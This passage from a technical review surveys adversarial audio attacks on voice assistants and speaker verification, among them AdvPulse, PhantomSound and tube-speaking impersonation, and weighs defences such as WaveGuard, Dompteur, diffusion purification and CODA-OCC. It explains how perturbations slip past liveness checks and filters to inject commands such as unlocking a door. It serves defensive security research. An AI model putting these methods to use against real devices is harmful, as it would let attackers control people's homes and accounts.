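where $v$ is the live voice, $\delta$ is the perturbation, $h_v$ and $h_\delta$ are the paths from the mouth and from the loudspeaker, and $w$ is background noise. If the check only has to establish whether a person is speaking, "yes" is the correct answer, even when the transcript is the attacker's.

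In the four-band example for Void, a perturbation may change $\rho$ only a little. Suppose the attacker adds a perturbation with the phone's spectrum and a tenth of the voice's power. The live voice's band powers rise from 70, 20, 7 and 3 units to 73, 22.5, 9.5 and 5, and $\rho$ rises from 0.93 to 0.95, less than a third of the way to the phone's value of almost exactly 1. With a hundredth of the power, $\rho$ stays at 0.93.

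The user also says the wake word, so the attacker doesn't have to forge it. But the user is in the room and may notice when the assistant does something other than what they asked. *AdvPulse* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2020) argues that by then the assistant may already have carried out the attacker's command, such as opening a door.

### Hitting a sentence at the right moment

Because the attacker knows neither the user's words nor when they will start, Li and colleagues use a pulse of about half a second and optimise it over many utterances and many delays at once. Leaving out a frequency filter and a term that shapes the pulse to resemble an everyday sound, they minimise

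$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,\tau,\,h,\,w}\Big[\, \ell\big( f( x + \delta_\tau * h + w ),\; t \big) \Big] + \alpha \lVert \delta \rVert$$

Here $x$ is an utterance from a training collection, $\delta_\tau$ is the pulse delayed by $\tau$, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for loudness. The other symbols have the same meaning as in the attacks that average over rooms. A short pulse can be enough because many models combine the features of all frames before producing an output, so changing a few frames can change the output.

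The pulse can play at any moment during the command but doesn't work outside it. The delays in the formula always place the whole pulse inside the utterance. If a hacked television played a half-second pulse every two seconds, the pulse would fall entirely inside a one-second command about 25% of the time and a two-second command about 75% of the time. An attacker could improve these odds by triggering the pulse when someone speaks, but would then also need a microphone in the room.

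*SpecPatch* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack meant to suppress the user's words instead of altering them. A sound patch of less than a second carries the attacker's command, and periodic noises stop the recogniser from picking up what the user says. The paper reports 100% success over the air while a user interferes. The attack requires complete knowledge of an open recogniser, so the result doesn't show whether it would work on an Echo.

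A third design, *AudioFool* (Fakih, Kanj and colleagues, 2023), builds the perturbation from a short repeating cycle, so its spectrum stays constant and a delay hardly changes it. It uses a cycle chosen to tolerate shifts of up to 30 milliseconds, roughly the time sound takes to travel 10 metres. A shorter cycle tolerates delay better but leaves the attacker less freedom to shape the sound. The attack is meant to stop commands from working (denial of service).

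VRifle, an attack from 2024, sends the perturbation as ultrasound. The user can't hear it, so the attacker can play it throughout the sentence and make it much stronger than an audible perturbation could be. VRifle can change the user's words or mute them. However, an ordinary television is unlikely to play strong ultrasound, so the attacker probably can't use one, and the attack also faces the defences against ultrasound described earlier.

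### AdvPulse and four live talkers

In the most direct test of AdvPulse, four people gave one-word commands to a phone while a nearby laptop, or a loudspeaker a metre away, played the pulse. The phone returned the attackers' word in 237 of 240 attempts. Without the pulse, it recognised more than 95% of the commands correctly.

This recogniser was easy to attack because it chooses among ten words, such as "on", "off", "left" and "right", and Li and colleagues had full access to its internals. An attacker who faces a general recogniser has to make it output one particular sentence out of millions.

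Loudness mattered a great deal. One participant spoke at 60 to 62 decibels in a quiet room, with the following results:

| Loudness of the pulse at the phone | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 45 dB | 64% (32 of 50) |
| 50 dB | 94% (47 of 50) |
| 55 dB | 100% (50 of 50) |
| 60 dB | 100% (50 of 50) |

At 50 decibels, the pulse had less than a tenth of the voice's power, about the level at which $\rho$ barely changed in the worked example. In a separate test, with the participant speaking more loudly and the volume setting fixed, the pulse worked every time from 1 and 1.5 metres away and 62% of the time from 5 metres.

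Li and colleagues also tested the attack in an office, a bedroom and a car, but with a second loudspeaker playing recorded commands in place of a person. The pulse changed 87% to 92% of the commands indoors and 78% in a moving car. The same kind of pulse made a speaker recognition system name the wrong person in 83% to 93% of the indoor attempts. These tests support the claim about timing but don't show whether the attack works on live voices, and nobody ran a liveness check on any of the recordings.

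A pulse over the first word of a three-word request about the kitchen lights made DeepSpeech transcribe the whole request as one to unlock the door, because DeepSpeech carries information forward from one moment to the next. The effect usually faded after two or three words, so a longer sentence needed two pulses. Li and colleagues point out that people's most common commands are only two to four words long.

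### PhantomSound at half a metre

*PhantomSound* (2023) applies the idea to commercial recognisers, using only their transcripts. The attacker records one of the victim's commands, queries the matching speech-to-text service, and waits for the victim to give the command again. The services often return no transcript for unclear audio, so the attacker can't tell how to adjust it. *PhantomSound* therefore builds its perturbations from fragments of speech sounds, which change the transcript a little at a time.

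The attack is unusually fast because it needs few queries. On the services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, an untargeted perturbation took 2 to 7 minutes and a targeted one took 10 to 35 minutes. Amazon's service responds slowly, so an untargeted perturbation took about an hour and a half there and a targeted one about nine hours. The low query count also makes the attack somewhat less reliable. The targeted attack succeeded 68% of the time, and the team found no perturbation that turned "call mom" into "call 911" on the Google and IBM services.

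In the over-the-air test, the team played the sounds through a small loudspeaker 50 centimetres from an iPhone and sent the phone's recordings to the services. Each cell in the table covers five sounds played five times.

| What the loudspeaker played | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole adversarial example, targeted | 76% | 80% | 80% | 84% |
| Perturbation over the user's speech, targeted | 68% | 72% | 72% | 76% |
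| Whole adversarial example, untargeted | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Perturbation over the user's speech, untargeted | 72% | 80% | 80% | 92% |

Playing the perturbation separately lowered the attack's success rate by only 8 percentage points in every targeted test. But the test sounds were selected from those that had already worked as audio files, so a new perturbation would succeed less often.

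### Devices, distance and delay

On devices, the targeted attack worked in 11 of 25 attempts on Google Home, 12 of 25 on Google Assistant, and 16 of 25 on each of Microsoft's Cortana and the Amazon Echo. These results appear to be for whole adversarial examples, because the counts for the four services in the same comparison match the first row of the table. If so, the loudspeaker also played the command, and a liveness check would have its usual chance of catching the attack.

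The difference between the two smart speakers may also be due to chance. The Wilson intervals are 27% to 63% for the Google Home and 45% to 80% for the Echo, and the real uncertainty is larger because the same few sounds were played repeatedly.

When the loudspeaker played only the perturbation over a user's command, untargeted attacks on the devices succeeded about 45% of the time on average, and targeted attacks succeeded less often. Untargeted attacks on the four services had averaged 81%. The devices' processing could explain much of the drop, since a beamformer aimed at the user would weaken a perturbation from another direction. The devices may also use different recognisers from the services.

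The researchers optimised each perturbation over several delays, hoping it would tolerate a mistiming of about 400 milliseconds, but the attack's success fell steadily as the delay grew. It also fell with distance and rose with loudness. The distance and loudness tests used a single perturbation, meant to change "turn right" to "turn left", played ten times in each condition in an apartment, a laboratory and outdoors.

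A perturbation made for one person transfers poorly to other people when the attacker wants a particular result. The team made four perturbations from one man's recordings and added them to the recorded commands of 100 other people. These perturbations produced the chosen word more than half the time for men, but less than 40% of the time for women. They produced some wrong word 98% of the time for men and 74% for women. An attacker with a perturbation made for one member of a household would therefore find it harder to turn another member's speech into a chosen command, but could still disrupt that speech fairly easily.

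Twenty volunteers listened to six perturbations while they pretended to talk to a voice assistant. Most heard something at short range, but fewer than half called it abnormal, and only 10% did so at 2 metres. Some thought they understood words, but they were always wrong.

### Filters that leave the perturbation intact

PhantomSound also reports tests in which 1,190 adversarial examples were passed through simple filters before being sent to the services. Removing everything above 4,000 hertz had almost no effect on the success rate. Halving the sampling rate from 16,000 to 8,000 samples a second lowered it from 100% to 92.4% at Microsoft, 87.5% at Amazon, 71.4% at IBM and 63.3% at Google. At 4,000 samples a second, the IBM and Amazon services resisted about 60% of the attacks, and Google's does not accept audio at that rate.

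Rounding the audio samples helped only IBM's service, where the attack's success rate fell to 73%, 61% and 47% as the rounding became coarser. The paper gives no figures for ordinary speech after the same processing, so it is unclear how much these partial gains would impair normal recognition.

Li and colleagues tested filters against AdvPulse and measured their effect on normal accuracy. No filter reduced the attack's success rate against the ten-word recogniser below 96.8%. MP3 compression cut its success rate against speaker recognition from 98.9% to 26.3%, but it also cut the system's accuracy on unaltered voices from 98% to 52.6%, which is too low for a usable defence.

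### Three liveness checks and one live voice

Of the papers on these attacks on commands, only *PhantomSound* tests how liveness checks respond to the mixture. The researchers rebuilt three single-microphone detectors: the CQCC baseline, a neural network called STC that won the 2017 replay challenge, and Void. A user gave a command while a loudspeaker played one of 20 perturbations, and a smartphone recorded both. The detectors accepted 95% to 100% of the recordings as live.

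For comparison, the team played 20 of Carlini and Wagner's examples and 10 from *Devil's Whisper* through a loudspeaker with nobody speaking. Void accepted fewer than 15% of these, while CQCC and STC accepted around 40%. Accepting that much ordinary loudspeaker sound suggests that the rebuilt CQCC and STC were poor detectors to begin with, so Void gives the informative comparison.

The result fits the principle, but "bypassing liveness detection" overstates it. Every recording included a live person, so the detectors were arguably correct to accept it. The paper doesn't report how often the same detectors accept the same commands without the perturbation, which the team would have needed to know to tell whether the perturbation left any trace. Even if the detectors accepted all 20 recordings, the true acceptance rate could still be 84%.

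A phone probably also recorded the voice from nearby, which helps the attacker because the live speech dominates the recording. A smart speaker across the room would pick up a weaker voice, and the loudspeaker might be closer to it than the user is. The team left out detectors with several microphones because they need extra hardware. That is a fair reason on a phone, but many smart speakers already have several microphones.

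Passing the check and changing the command were also tested in separate experiments, and an attack must do both to succeed. If the two are independent, 45% success on the devices and 95% acceptance by the check give a combined success rate of about 43%. Even if they are not independent, it would be between 40% and 45% at those rates.

The weaker assumption is that the two rates hold under the same conditions. The 45% comes from commercial devices and the 95% from smartphone recordings. An attacker who turns up the volume to reach a distant device raises the first rate but may lower the second. The 43% also counts any wrong result as a success. The rate for a command the attacker chooses, which is what matters for unlocking a door, would be lower.

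### When the attacker does the talking

An attacker who can speak to the device in person doesn't have to guess when to play the adversarial sound. In *Attack on Practical Speaker Verification System Using Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) consider an app that asks the user to read a new text each time, such as random numbers, then checks for replay, for the right speaker and for the right words. The attacker reads the text aloud while a nearby laptop plays a perturbation that makes the verifier accept the voice as the victim's.

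Zhang and colleagues optimised the perturbation in two stages, first to get past the verifier and then to shrink the perturbation's spectrum so that another model could still recognise the words. They knew the verifier's internals but nothing about the other two checks. They also measured the acoustic response of the meeting room where they ran the test. An attacker could do this in a room he can enter, but not from a hacked television.

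Two men took turns as attacker and victim, each reading 15 new sentences with the microphone 1.7 metres from the talker, and the attack worked every time. A version with only the first stage worked 80% of the time. Google's speech service got 15.0% of the words wrong with the full perturbation playing, compared with 11.4% without it and 17.8% with random noise at the same peak level. The perturbation would therefore have little effect on the speech check, although an app that requires every word to be correct would reject many genuine users even without an attack.

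The replay check was harder to pass. It accepted 67.7% of 120 recordings made with a live attacker, compared with 37.7% of 45 adversarial examples from earlier attacks, which were played entirely through a loudspeaker.

The 67.7% rate may be well below PhantomSound's 95% because the detector, the best entry in the 2019 replay challenge, picked up the laptop. The detector may equally have rejected people because they were in an unfamiliar room, as many detectors do, and the paper does not report its results for the same people speaking without a perturbation. In either case, a smart speaker's designer should not assume that a live voice guarantees acceptance.

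In a home, this attack suits a visitor more than a hacker. The visitor could buy something or open a door in the owner's name while a phone plays audio in their pocket. A spoken challenge does not stop the attack, because the attacker can speak the new words live.

### Speaking through a tube

A person can also change their voice without any electronics. A tube held to the mouth resonates at certain frequencies. If it is open at both ends and has length $L$, these are roughly

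$$f_n = \frac{n\,c}{2L}, \qquad n = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$$

where $c$ is the speed of sound. A tube 34 centimetres long strengthens the voice near 500 hertz, 1,000 hertz and so on. The throat and mouth shape a voice in the same way, and speaker verification relies heavily on that shape. The tube therefore acts as a perturbation, one that the attacker controls only by changing the tube.

*Tubes Among Us* (2023) tested speaking through a tube against models that identify speakers and found that people could reliably pass as someone else. This attack is difficult for liveness checks to detect because the sound doesn't come from a loudspeaker, so there is no magnet, vibrating enclosure or second recording to find. The attacker's lips and chest move as he talks, and a wearable sensor on him would confirm that he is speaking.

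VoShield might happen to do better against tubes, because the far end of a tube doesn't change size as a talking mouth does. It could therefore classify a tube as a loudspeaker, though nobody seems to have tested this. Speaking through a tube doesn't hide the command and would look odd to anyone watching, so the attack is a greater threat over the phone than in a living room.

### Noticing a second source

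Since the live voice is genuine, a detector has to look for other signs of the attack in the recording. With one microphone, it could examine short stretches of the command separately. PhantomSound's fragments last 50 to 300 milliseconds and AdvPulse's pulse lasts about half a second. Void dilutes such short sounds because it adds up power over the whole command. However, short stretches contain less evidence, and a detector that makes many decisions per command has many chances to wrongly reject a genuine one.

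Several microphones offer better evidence, because the voice and the perturbation usually come from different directions. For two microphones a distance $d$ apart, sound arrives at one later than at the other by

$$\Delta t = \frac{d \cos\theta}{c}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the source and the line through the microphones. Take microphones 10 centimetres apart and a user at the same distance from both, so that the delay is zero. A television in line with them produces a delay of 0.29 milliseconds, or nearly five samples at 16,000 samples a second. If some frequencies show one delay and others show another at the same instant, two sources are playing.

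The method fails when the sources are close together. If Zhang and colleagues' laptop had been 30 centimetres to one side of the talker, the angle between them at 1.7 metres would have been about 10 degrees. That gives a difference of less than one sample, which echoes would easily blur.

A second source is also normal in a home. A detector that refused every command with two sources would stop working whenever the television was on. A usable detector would have to decide whether the second sound affects the transcript. The speaker could separate the two sounds, as the HomePod already does with competing talkers, transcribe the user's voice alone, and ask for confirmation if the result differs from the transcript of the mixture. None of the tests above included such a step.

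Liu, Li and their co-workers proposed a check for audio language models that separates overlapping sounds and tests whether the voices match. It might catch PhantomSound, whose perturbations consist of fragments of other people's speech, if the fragments are long enough to compare. It would probably miss AdvPulse, because AdvPulse's pulse resembles birdsong or a phone notification rather than a voice.

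Wearable sensors that measure the body's vibrations could help against these attacks, although they were not designed to. Such a sensor picks up the wearer's speech but very little of a quiet sound from across the room. Checking that its signal broadly matches the microphone's would not be enough, because the wearer really did speak. But if the sensor's signal is clear enough to transcribe, the assistant could compare the words from both signals and detect a mismatch, such as a request to turn off the lights in one and a command to unlock the door in the other.

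## Defences aimed at the adversarial perturbation

Other defences try to detect or remove the perturbation itself, whether or not the sound came from a loudspeaker. They could catch an adversarial pulse played while a person is speaking, which a liveness check may accept because the voice is live. They also work on audio files that never passed through a microphone. They don't stop a plain recording of the owner's voice, because it contains no perturbation.

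Many of these defences rely on the fragility of adversarial examples. The device alters each command slightly and checks whether the transcript changes. Carlini and Wagner could make their adversarial examples withstand faint noise by making the perturbation louder, so the useful measure of such a defence is how much louder an attacker who knows about it has to make the perturbation.

### Altering the sound and comparing transcripts

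A device could round each audio sample more coarsely, lower the sampling rate and raise it again, or filter out some frequencies. When researchers tried filters against PhantomSound, most gave partial protection at best. In *WaveGuard* (2021), Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues use such alterations as a test instead of a cure. The recogniser $f$ transcribes the command $x$ and an altered copy $g(x)$, and the device raises an alarm if the two transcripts differ too much:

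$$\frac{\text{edits between } f(x) \text{ and } f(g(x))}{\text{length of the longer transcript}} > t$$

The edits are the letters added, removed or replaced to turn one transcript into the other, and $t$ is a threshold. If "turn off the light" becomes "turn of the light", the result is one edit over 18 characters, including spaces, or about 0.06. The transcript of an adversarial example often reverts to something close to the original sentence, so most of its letters change.

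Besides rounding, resampling and filtering, Hussain and colleagues tried two ways of rebuilding the sound from a compact summary of speech. One keeps only the energy in frequency bands spaced roughly to match human hearing (a mel spectrogram). The other, linear predictive coding, models the throat and mouth as a filter and replaces the vocal cord signal with noise.

The first test used existing attacks on 100 clips from Common Voice. Every alteration gave at least 95% accuracy in identifying clips when the attack aimed at a chosen phrase. That included an attack optimised for simulated rooms, so a perturbation that tolerates echoes doesn't necessarily tolerate these alterations. Accuracy was 83% to 92% for an untargeted perturbation, which changes the transcript less drastically.

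The researchers then built an adaptive attack, which looks for a perturbation that produces the attacker's phrase both before and after the alteration. The table gives the perturbation's peak relative to the recording's peak at the point where the detector did no better than guessing. With no defence, the attack needed a relative peak of −45 decibels.

| Alteration | Accuracy on Carlini and Wagner's attack | Perturbation that reduced the detector to guessing |
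|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 99.5% | −44 dB |
| Coarser rounding | 98.5% | −37 dB |
| Resampling | 100% | −33 dB |
| Linear predictive coding | 100% | −17 dB |
| Mel spectrogram | 100% | −15 dB |

The five alterations perform similarly in the first column, but an informed attacker can defeat filtering with almost no difficulty. With rounding, the adaptive examples' transcripts usually changed less than those of clean speech, so the check would have been more likely to accept the attack than the owner's speech. The two rebuilding methods are much better. At −29 decibels, the mel spectrogram was still right 95.5% of the time and linear predictive coding 86%.

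These adaptive examples were fed to DeepSpeech as files, not played over the air. Over-the-air attacks already need a loud perturbation, which for Ettenhofer and colleagues was only about 16 decibels weaker than the speech. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one compares peaks and the other power, but −15 decibels is clearly within the range that over-the-air attacks use. The perturbation would still have to survive the room's acoustics and evade the detector at once, which might require it to be louder than either would alone.

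WaveGuard adds no transcription errors to clean speech, because the device can still act on the first transcript. Its drawbacks are false alarms and delay. Hussain and colleagues could catch nearly all the existing targeted attacks without flagging any clean clip. However, they tested only 100 clean clips, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.7%. At that rate, a household giving twenty commands a day would get about five false alarms a week. The better alterations are also slower. On a server processor, the mel spectrogram took 0.57 seconds and linear predictive coding took 0.78, well over the 0.1-second limit that engineers had given Void's designers. The recogniser also has to run twice, although it can do both runs at the same time.

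### Comparing parts of one recording

A speech recogniser should transcribe the first half of a sentence in much the same way whether or not it receives the second half. With an adversarial example, the transcription tends to change because the attacker tunes the perturbation to the whole recording. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018) introduced a check based on this difference, in which the device transcribes an opening stretch of the recording alone and compares the result with the start of the full transcript. The paper reported that this check resisted adaptive attacks, while simple alterations of the input failed against them. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) called the check light-weight, simple and highly effective against traditional attacks.

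*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) defeated the check. The 2018 paper had tried almost the right adaptive attack, but that attack often failed even with no limit on loudness. This suggested a fault in the attack, because an attacker who can add unlimited sound can always replace the recording with the command. The 2020 attack alters the recording so that the system transcribes all of it as the attacker's phrase and its opening stretch as the beginning of that phrase. Because a device may pick the length of that stretch at random, the attack does this for three lengths at once.

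The attack fooled both the recogniser and the check every time. The median perturbation peaked at 46 on a scale of 65,536 steps, compared with 41 with no defence, a difference of 1 decibel.

The 2020 paper found the same pattern in image recognition, where researchers had reported good results against attacks that ignored the defence or adaptive attacks that were too weak. One defence combined several image classifiers and reported 48% accuracy under attack. Larger attack steps cut that to 26%, more steps cut it to 10%, and a different kind of attack cut it to zero. An attack can fail because the defence works or because the attacker gave up too early, and a defence's designers have little incentive to look for a stronger attack. The paper treats it as a warning sign when an adaptive attack does no better than one that ignores the defence.

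Another check compares several recognisers' transcripts of the same recording. It depends on adversarial examples failing to transfer between recognisers, as Abdullah and colleagues found for gradient-based examples. However, an attacker who knows the recognisers can optimise against all of them together. Attacks such as Occam, which start from a recording of the command, might fool several recognisers without being optimised against each one.

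### Removing what people cannot hear

Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, start from the assumption that some adversarial examples will always work. Their aim is to make them audible. They changed Kaldi to discard frequencies outside 200 to 7,000 hertz and any sound that masking hides from people, using the same kind of hearing thresholds that attackers use to hide perturbations. With $S$ as the strength of the sound at one moment and frequency, and $H$ as the hearing threshold there, the system keeps the sound only if

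$$S > H + \Phi$$

in decibels. Setting $\Phi$ to 0 removes what people can't hear, and a higher value also removes faint sounds that they can. They then retrained the recogniser on the filtered speech.

Ordinary Kaldi got 5.90% of words wrong on a test set of read newspaper sentences. With both filters, the rate was 6.10% at $\Phi = 0$ and 7.83% at $\Phi = 14$, the latter about a third higher than ordinary Kaldi's. An unmodified Kaldi got 8.74% wrong on filtered speech, which suggests that it had been relying partly on sounds people can't hear.

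The adaptive attack had full knowledge of the filters and tried to hide one phrase in each of 50 spoken sentences.

| System | Successful examples | Speech relative to the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB stronger |
| $\Phi = 0$ | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB stronger |
| $\Phi = 6$ | 46 of 50 | 4.7 dB weaker |
| $\Phi = 9$ | 27 of 50 | 7.1 dB weaker |
| $\Phi = 12$ | 2 of 50 | 15.6 dB weaker |
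| $\Phi = 14$ | None | |

These are the most convincing figures for any defence in this section, because the defence's effect on recognition of clean speech is known and the attacker knew about the defence. The paper's main claim is that the defence forces the attacker to add 24.33 decibels more perturbation, but this figure compares the average for ordinary Kaldi, attacked with masking, with the average at $\Phi = 12$, which comes from two examples. Zero successes in 50 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 7%. Frequency filtering alone achieved little. With a band of 300 to 5,000 hertz, 18 of 20 attacks still worked, and the perturbation was no louder than with wider bands because the attacker moved it into the remaining frequencies.

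The attack works better in music than in speech. At $\Phi = 6$, 45 of 50 examples hidden in music worked, and the music was 16 decibels stronger than the perturbation. At $\Phi = 12$, only 3 worked, and the music and the perturbation were about equally strong. Eisenhofer and colleagues attribute the higher ratios to how their measure handles music and say the examples sound about equally distorted.

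Eisenhofer and colleagues asked 355 people to rate the sound quality of six versions of each clip, including the untouched original. People clearly rated the examples made against Dompteur as worse. However, they were comparing the versions side by side, and listeners who hear noise may not recognise it as an attack. In earlier tests of over-the-air attacks, many who noticed noise blamed a cheap loudspeaker. Those attacks were already audible, so Dompteur may help less in a living room than it does against sound files. Eisenhofer and colleagues fed every sound directly to the recogniser and left loudspeaker tests for later. They expect attacks played through a loudspeaker to need even more distortion, in which case a smaller $\Phi$, which causes fewer transcription errors, might be enough.

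### Cleaning the sound with a generative model

A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to turn noise into realistic sound by removing a little noise at a time. AudioPure, which *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) introduced, uses one to clean a command before recognition. It first buries the perturbation in random noise,

$$x_t = \sqrt{a}\; x + \sqrt{1-a}\;\, n$$

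where $n$ is the noise and $a$, a number just below 1, sets how much of the original remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise and fills in what clean speech would probably have sounded like. The recogniser needs no retraining, and the designers don't have to anticipate particular attacks.

Adding more noise removes more of the perturbation but also does more damage to clean speech, and with too much noise the model can't reliably recover the words. This is less of a problem for systems that choose among a few single words than for those that transcribe whole sentences. AudioPure covers the single-word case, and a later system, WavePurifier, extends the method to longer speech.

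An adaptive attacker needs a perturbation that survives different random noise each time, so a gradient computed once is a poor guide. Attackers usually average over many attempts, much as over-the-air attacks average over rooms. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* did this against ME-Net, an image defence with a similar design that deletes random pixels and reconstructs them, and cut the accuracy of its strongest version from 50% to 32%. The same type of classifier kept more than 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone, so the reconstruction step seems to have made it less robust. AudioPure works on audio and uses a diffusion model, which is a far better restorer, but its reported successes are weak evidence unless the attack averaged over the noise.

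Two papers from 2026 adapt the method to other tasks. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* concerns systems that recognise voices. It describes a rival purifier, DAP, which gives better sound quality because it skips the added noise, but takes longer to run and needs a lot of adversarial audio for training. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* adjusts the strength of cleaning for each recording. It points out that cleaning for speech recognition only has to preserve the words, while a deepfake detector depends on subtle traces of synthesis that cleaning could erase. The same problem would affect a smart speaker's liveness check, so the check should examine the sound before any cleaning.

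The evidence from 2026 is mostly about digitally computed perturbations, not sounds played over the air. The speaker-verification paper's preliminary comparison of AudioPure variants used a 50-step gradient attack, which does not test sound that has travelled across a room. The detectors tested against AudioHijack also received audio files directly rather than through a microphone.

### Training on attacks, and proving a limit

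Adversarial training changes the recogniser itself. At every step, the designers attack the current model and then train it to answer correctly anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y$ is the correct transcript and $\epsilon$ is the loudest perturbation the training allows for. Hussain and colleagues consider such training more robust to adaptive attacks than altering the input, but it needs much more computation. Results on images support the claim about robustness. Adversarial training kept accuracy above 40% on a standard set of small photos, while three defences that combined several models ended at 5% or less. The adversarially trained classifier was still wrong more than half the time, which is too often to consider it secure.

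Adversarial training takes even more computation for speech, since an attack on a recogniser can take thousands of steps per clip and training would have to repeat it for a whole speech collection. Training with a faster, weaker attack may leave the model open to a thorough one. Adversarial training also tends to reduce accuracy on clean inputs, at least for images. Xu and colleagues add that it protects one layer of a voice system against particular attacks. There is also no reason to expect it to help against perturbations louder than the training limit $\epsilon$, and playback in a room requires loud ones.

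Random smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee instead. The device adds fresh random noise to many copies of a command, lets the model classify each one and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning answer comes up with probability $p$ above one half, no perturbation can change the result as long as

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2 < \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

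where $\lVert \delta \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared samples and $\Phi^{-1}$ is now the inverse of the normal distribution function, unrelated to Dompteur's setting. The attacker's knowledge makes no difference, so an adaptive attack can't break the guarantee within that limit.

The limit is very small for sound. A one-second command has 16,000 samples, and for $p = 0.99$ the right-hand side is $2.33\,\sigma$. Spread over all the samples, the allowed perturbation has a typical size of $2.33\,\sigma/\sqrt{16{,}000}$, or about $\sigma/54$, which is 35 decibels quieter than the noise the device adds. If the recogniser needs speech to be 20 decibels above the noise, the guarantee covers only perturbations at least 55 decibels below the speech. Perturbations in over-the-air attacks are often less than 20 decibels below the original sound. Raising $p$ to 0.999999 raises the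 limit by only about 6 decibels.

Smoothing may stop many attacks that its guarantee doesn't cover, but that claim would need the same adaptive testing as any other. Establishing $p = 0.99$ with 95% confidence takes about 300 noisy copies that all give the same answer. The method is less suited to a recogniser that transcribes sentences than to one that picks from ten words, because most of the copies will rarely produce exactly the same long transcript.

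### AdvSV 2.0

*Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), by Wang, Lei and colleagues, presents AdvSV 2.0, a test collection of 628,000 samples lasting 800 hours. About 93% of the samples were played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone. The collection covers speaker verification, so each sample is meant to pass as another person's voice, and the words don't matter.

The paper counts eight target models, but only four are separate verifiers. The other four are the possible groups of three of those verifiers. Three loudspeakers priced from about $50 to $300 played the sounds, and three phones priced from about $310 to $900 recorded them. The loudspeakers and phones were 0.3 metres apart in a soundproof studio, so the collection shows how devices change a perturbation but very little about how rooms do. Much of the collection's size comes from repetition, since the same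 attack recorded with nine pairs of devices counts nine times.

Attacks designed with full knowledge of a verifier always succeeded when the audio was fed in directly. Playing the audio over the air made almost no difference for three of the four verifiers, but the success rate against the fourth, RawNet, fell to 33.5%. Wang, Lei and their co-workers attribute this drop to RawNet learning its own features from the raw waveform, while the others start from cepstral features, which imitate human hearing and change less in playback.

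To make up for losses in playback and recording, one attack uses a neural network trained on about 12.5 hours of speech to predict how a recording will sound after a given loudspeaker has played it to a given phone. The attack starts from such a prediction and adjusts the sound until it still fools the verifier after a second simulated playback. The network replaces the room responses that other attacks average over.

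| Attack built on | Verifier attacked | Without the simulator | With the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet | RawNet | 33.5% | 66.9% |
| The other three | RawNet | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| ECAPA | ECAPA | 100% | 100% |
| The other three | ECAPA | 57.8% | 75.8% |

The paper reports that the simulator raised success by 17.8 percentage points on average. The four averages in the table give a gain of about 13 points, or 17.6 if the case already at 100% is excluded. The paper also says attacks keep a success rate of "at least 33.5%" after playback, but that is the lowest result without the simulator, and the lowest average with it is 66.9%. The simulator helped greatly in two cases and barely in the others, so its benefit depends on how much playback had weakened the attack.

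### What an 11.2% error means at home

The same paper proposes a detector, CODA-OCC, which trains only on genuine speech to avoid the risk of learning only the attacks in its training set. A neural network maps each recording to a point in a high-dimensional space, and training draws genuine recordings together inside a sphere. The detector classes any recording that lands too far from the centre as adversarial. The simple version handled new recording conditions badly, wrongly flagging 65.7% of genuine clips from YouTube, compared with 8% of genuine audiobook recordings, the kind of speech it was trained on.

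CODA-OCC adds two steps. It fits a separate sphere to the features from each of several wav2vec 2.0 layers, and it trains the network to represent audiobooks and YouTube clips similarly. These changes cut the equal error rate from 37.4% to 11.2%, compared with 19.8% for an existing detector that resynthesises the sound and checks whether the verifier's score changes.

At an average false-positive rate of 11.2%, a household that gives twenty genuine commands a day would have about two of them flagged. The detector flagged 2.6% of genuine audiobook clips but 19.9% of genuine YouTube clips, which contain background noise and several talkers. A living room with the television on is probably closer to the YouTube clips, and the resulting four false alarms a day would be intolerable. If one command in a thousand were an attack, fewer than 1% of alarms would be real.

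If the attempts were independent, an attacker with ten different sounds would have about a 70% chance of getting at least one past the detector, though that sound would still have to fool the verifier. The detector might therefore work as one of several signals, for example to trigger a spoken confirmation before a purchase, but not as a check on every command.

Even the 11.2% may overstate how well CODA-OCC works. The genuine clips came straight from existing speech collections, while most of the adversarial ones had been played through a loudspeaker and recorded on a phone. The detector could have learned to recognise that second recording instead of the perturbation, and a test on replayed but unaltered speech would have shown which. If it learned to recognise the recording, it is partly a liveness check and might flag genuine commands recorded across a room. The attacks in the test also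 targeted only the verifiers. Wang, Lei and their co-workers report no adaptive attack on CODA-OCC, although an attacker who knew the detector could also minimise the distance from the centre that it measures.

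## What smart speakers on the market check

The detectors described so far are research prototypes. Amazon, Google and Apple instead offer voice profiles. A voice profile is a stored model of one household member's voice, which the device compares with each command. This comparison is a form of speaker verification, so it doesn't check whether the voice came from a loudspeaker.

### What a recognised voice unlocks

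Amazon, Google and Apple present voice profiles mainly as a convenience. According to Amazon's *What Is Alexa Voice ID?*, Alexa uses the profile to call people by name, read out their own calendar and messages, and skip news they have already heard. Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices*, which also covers the newer Gemini for Home assistant, describes similar uses for calendars, commutes and music. On the HomePod, a recognised person can turn on Personal Requests, which include sending and reading messages, making phone calls and checking the calendar, according to Apple's *Set up voice recognition on HomePod or HomePod mini*.

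The voice profile does not affect whether the device wakes. In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, a study of 11 smart speakers, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) explain that manufacturers expect visitors to use the speakers, so the wake word works for anyone.

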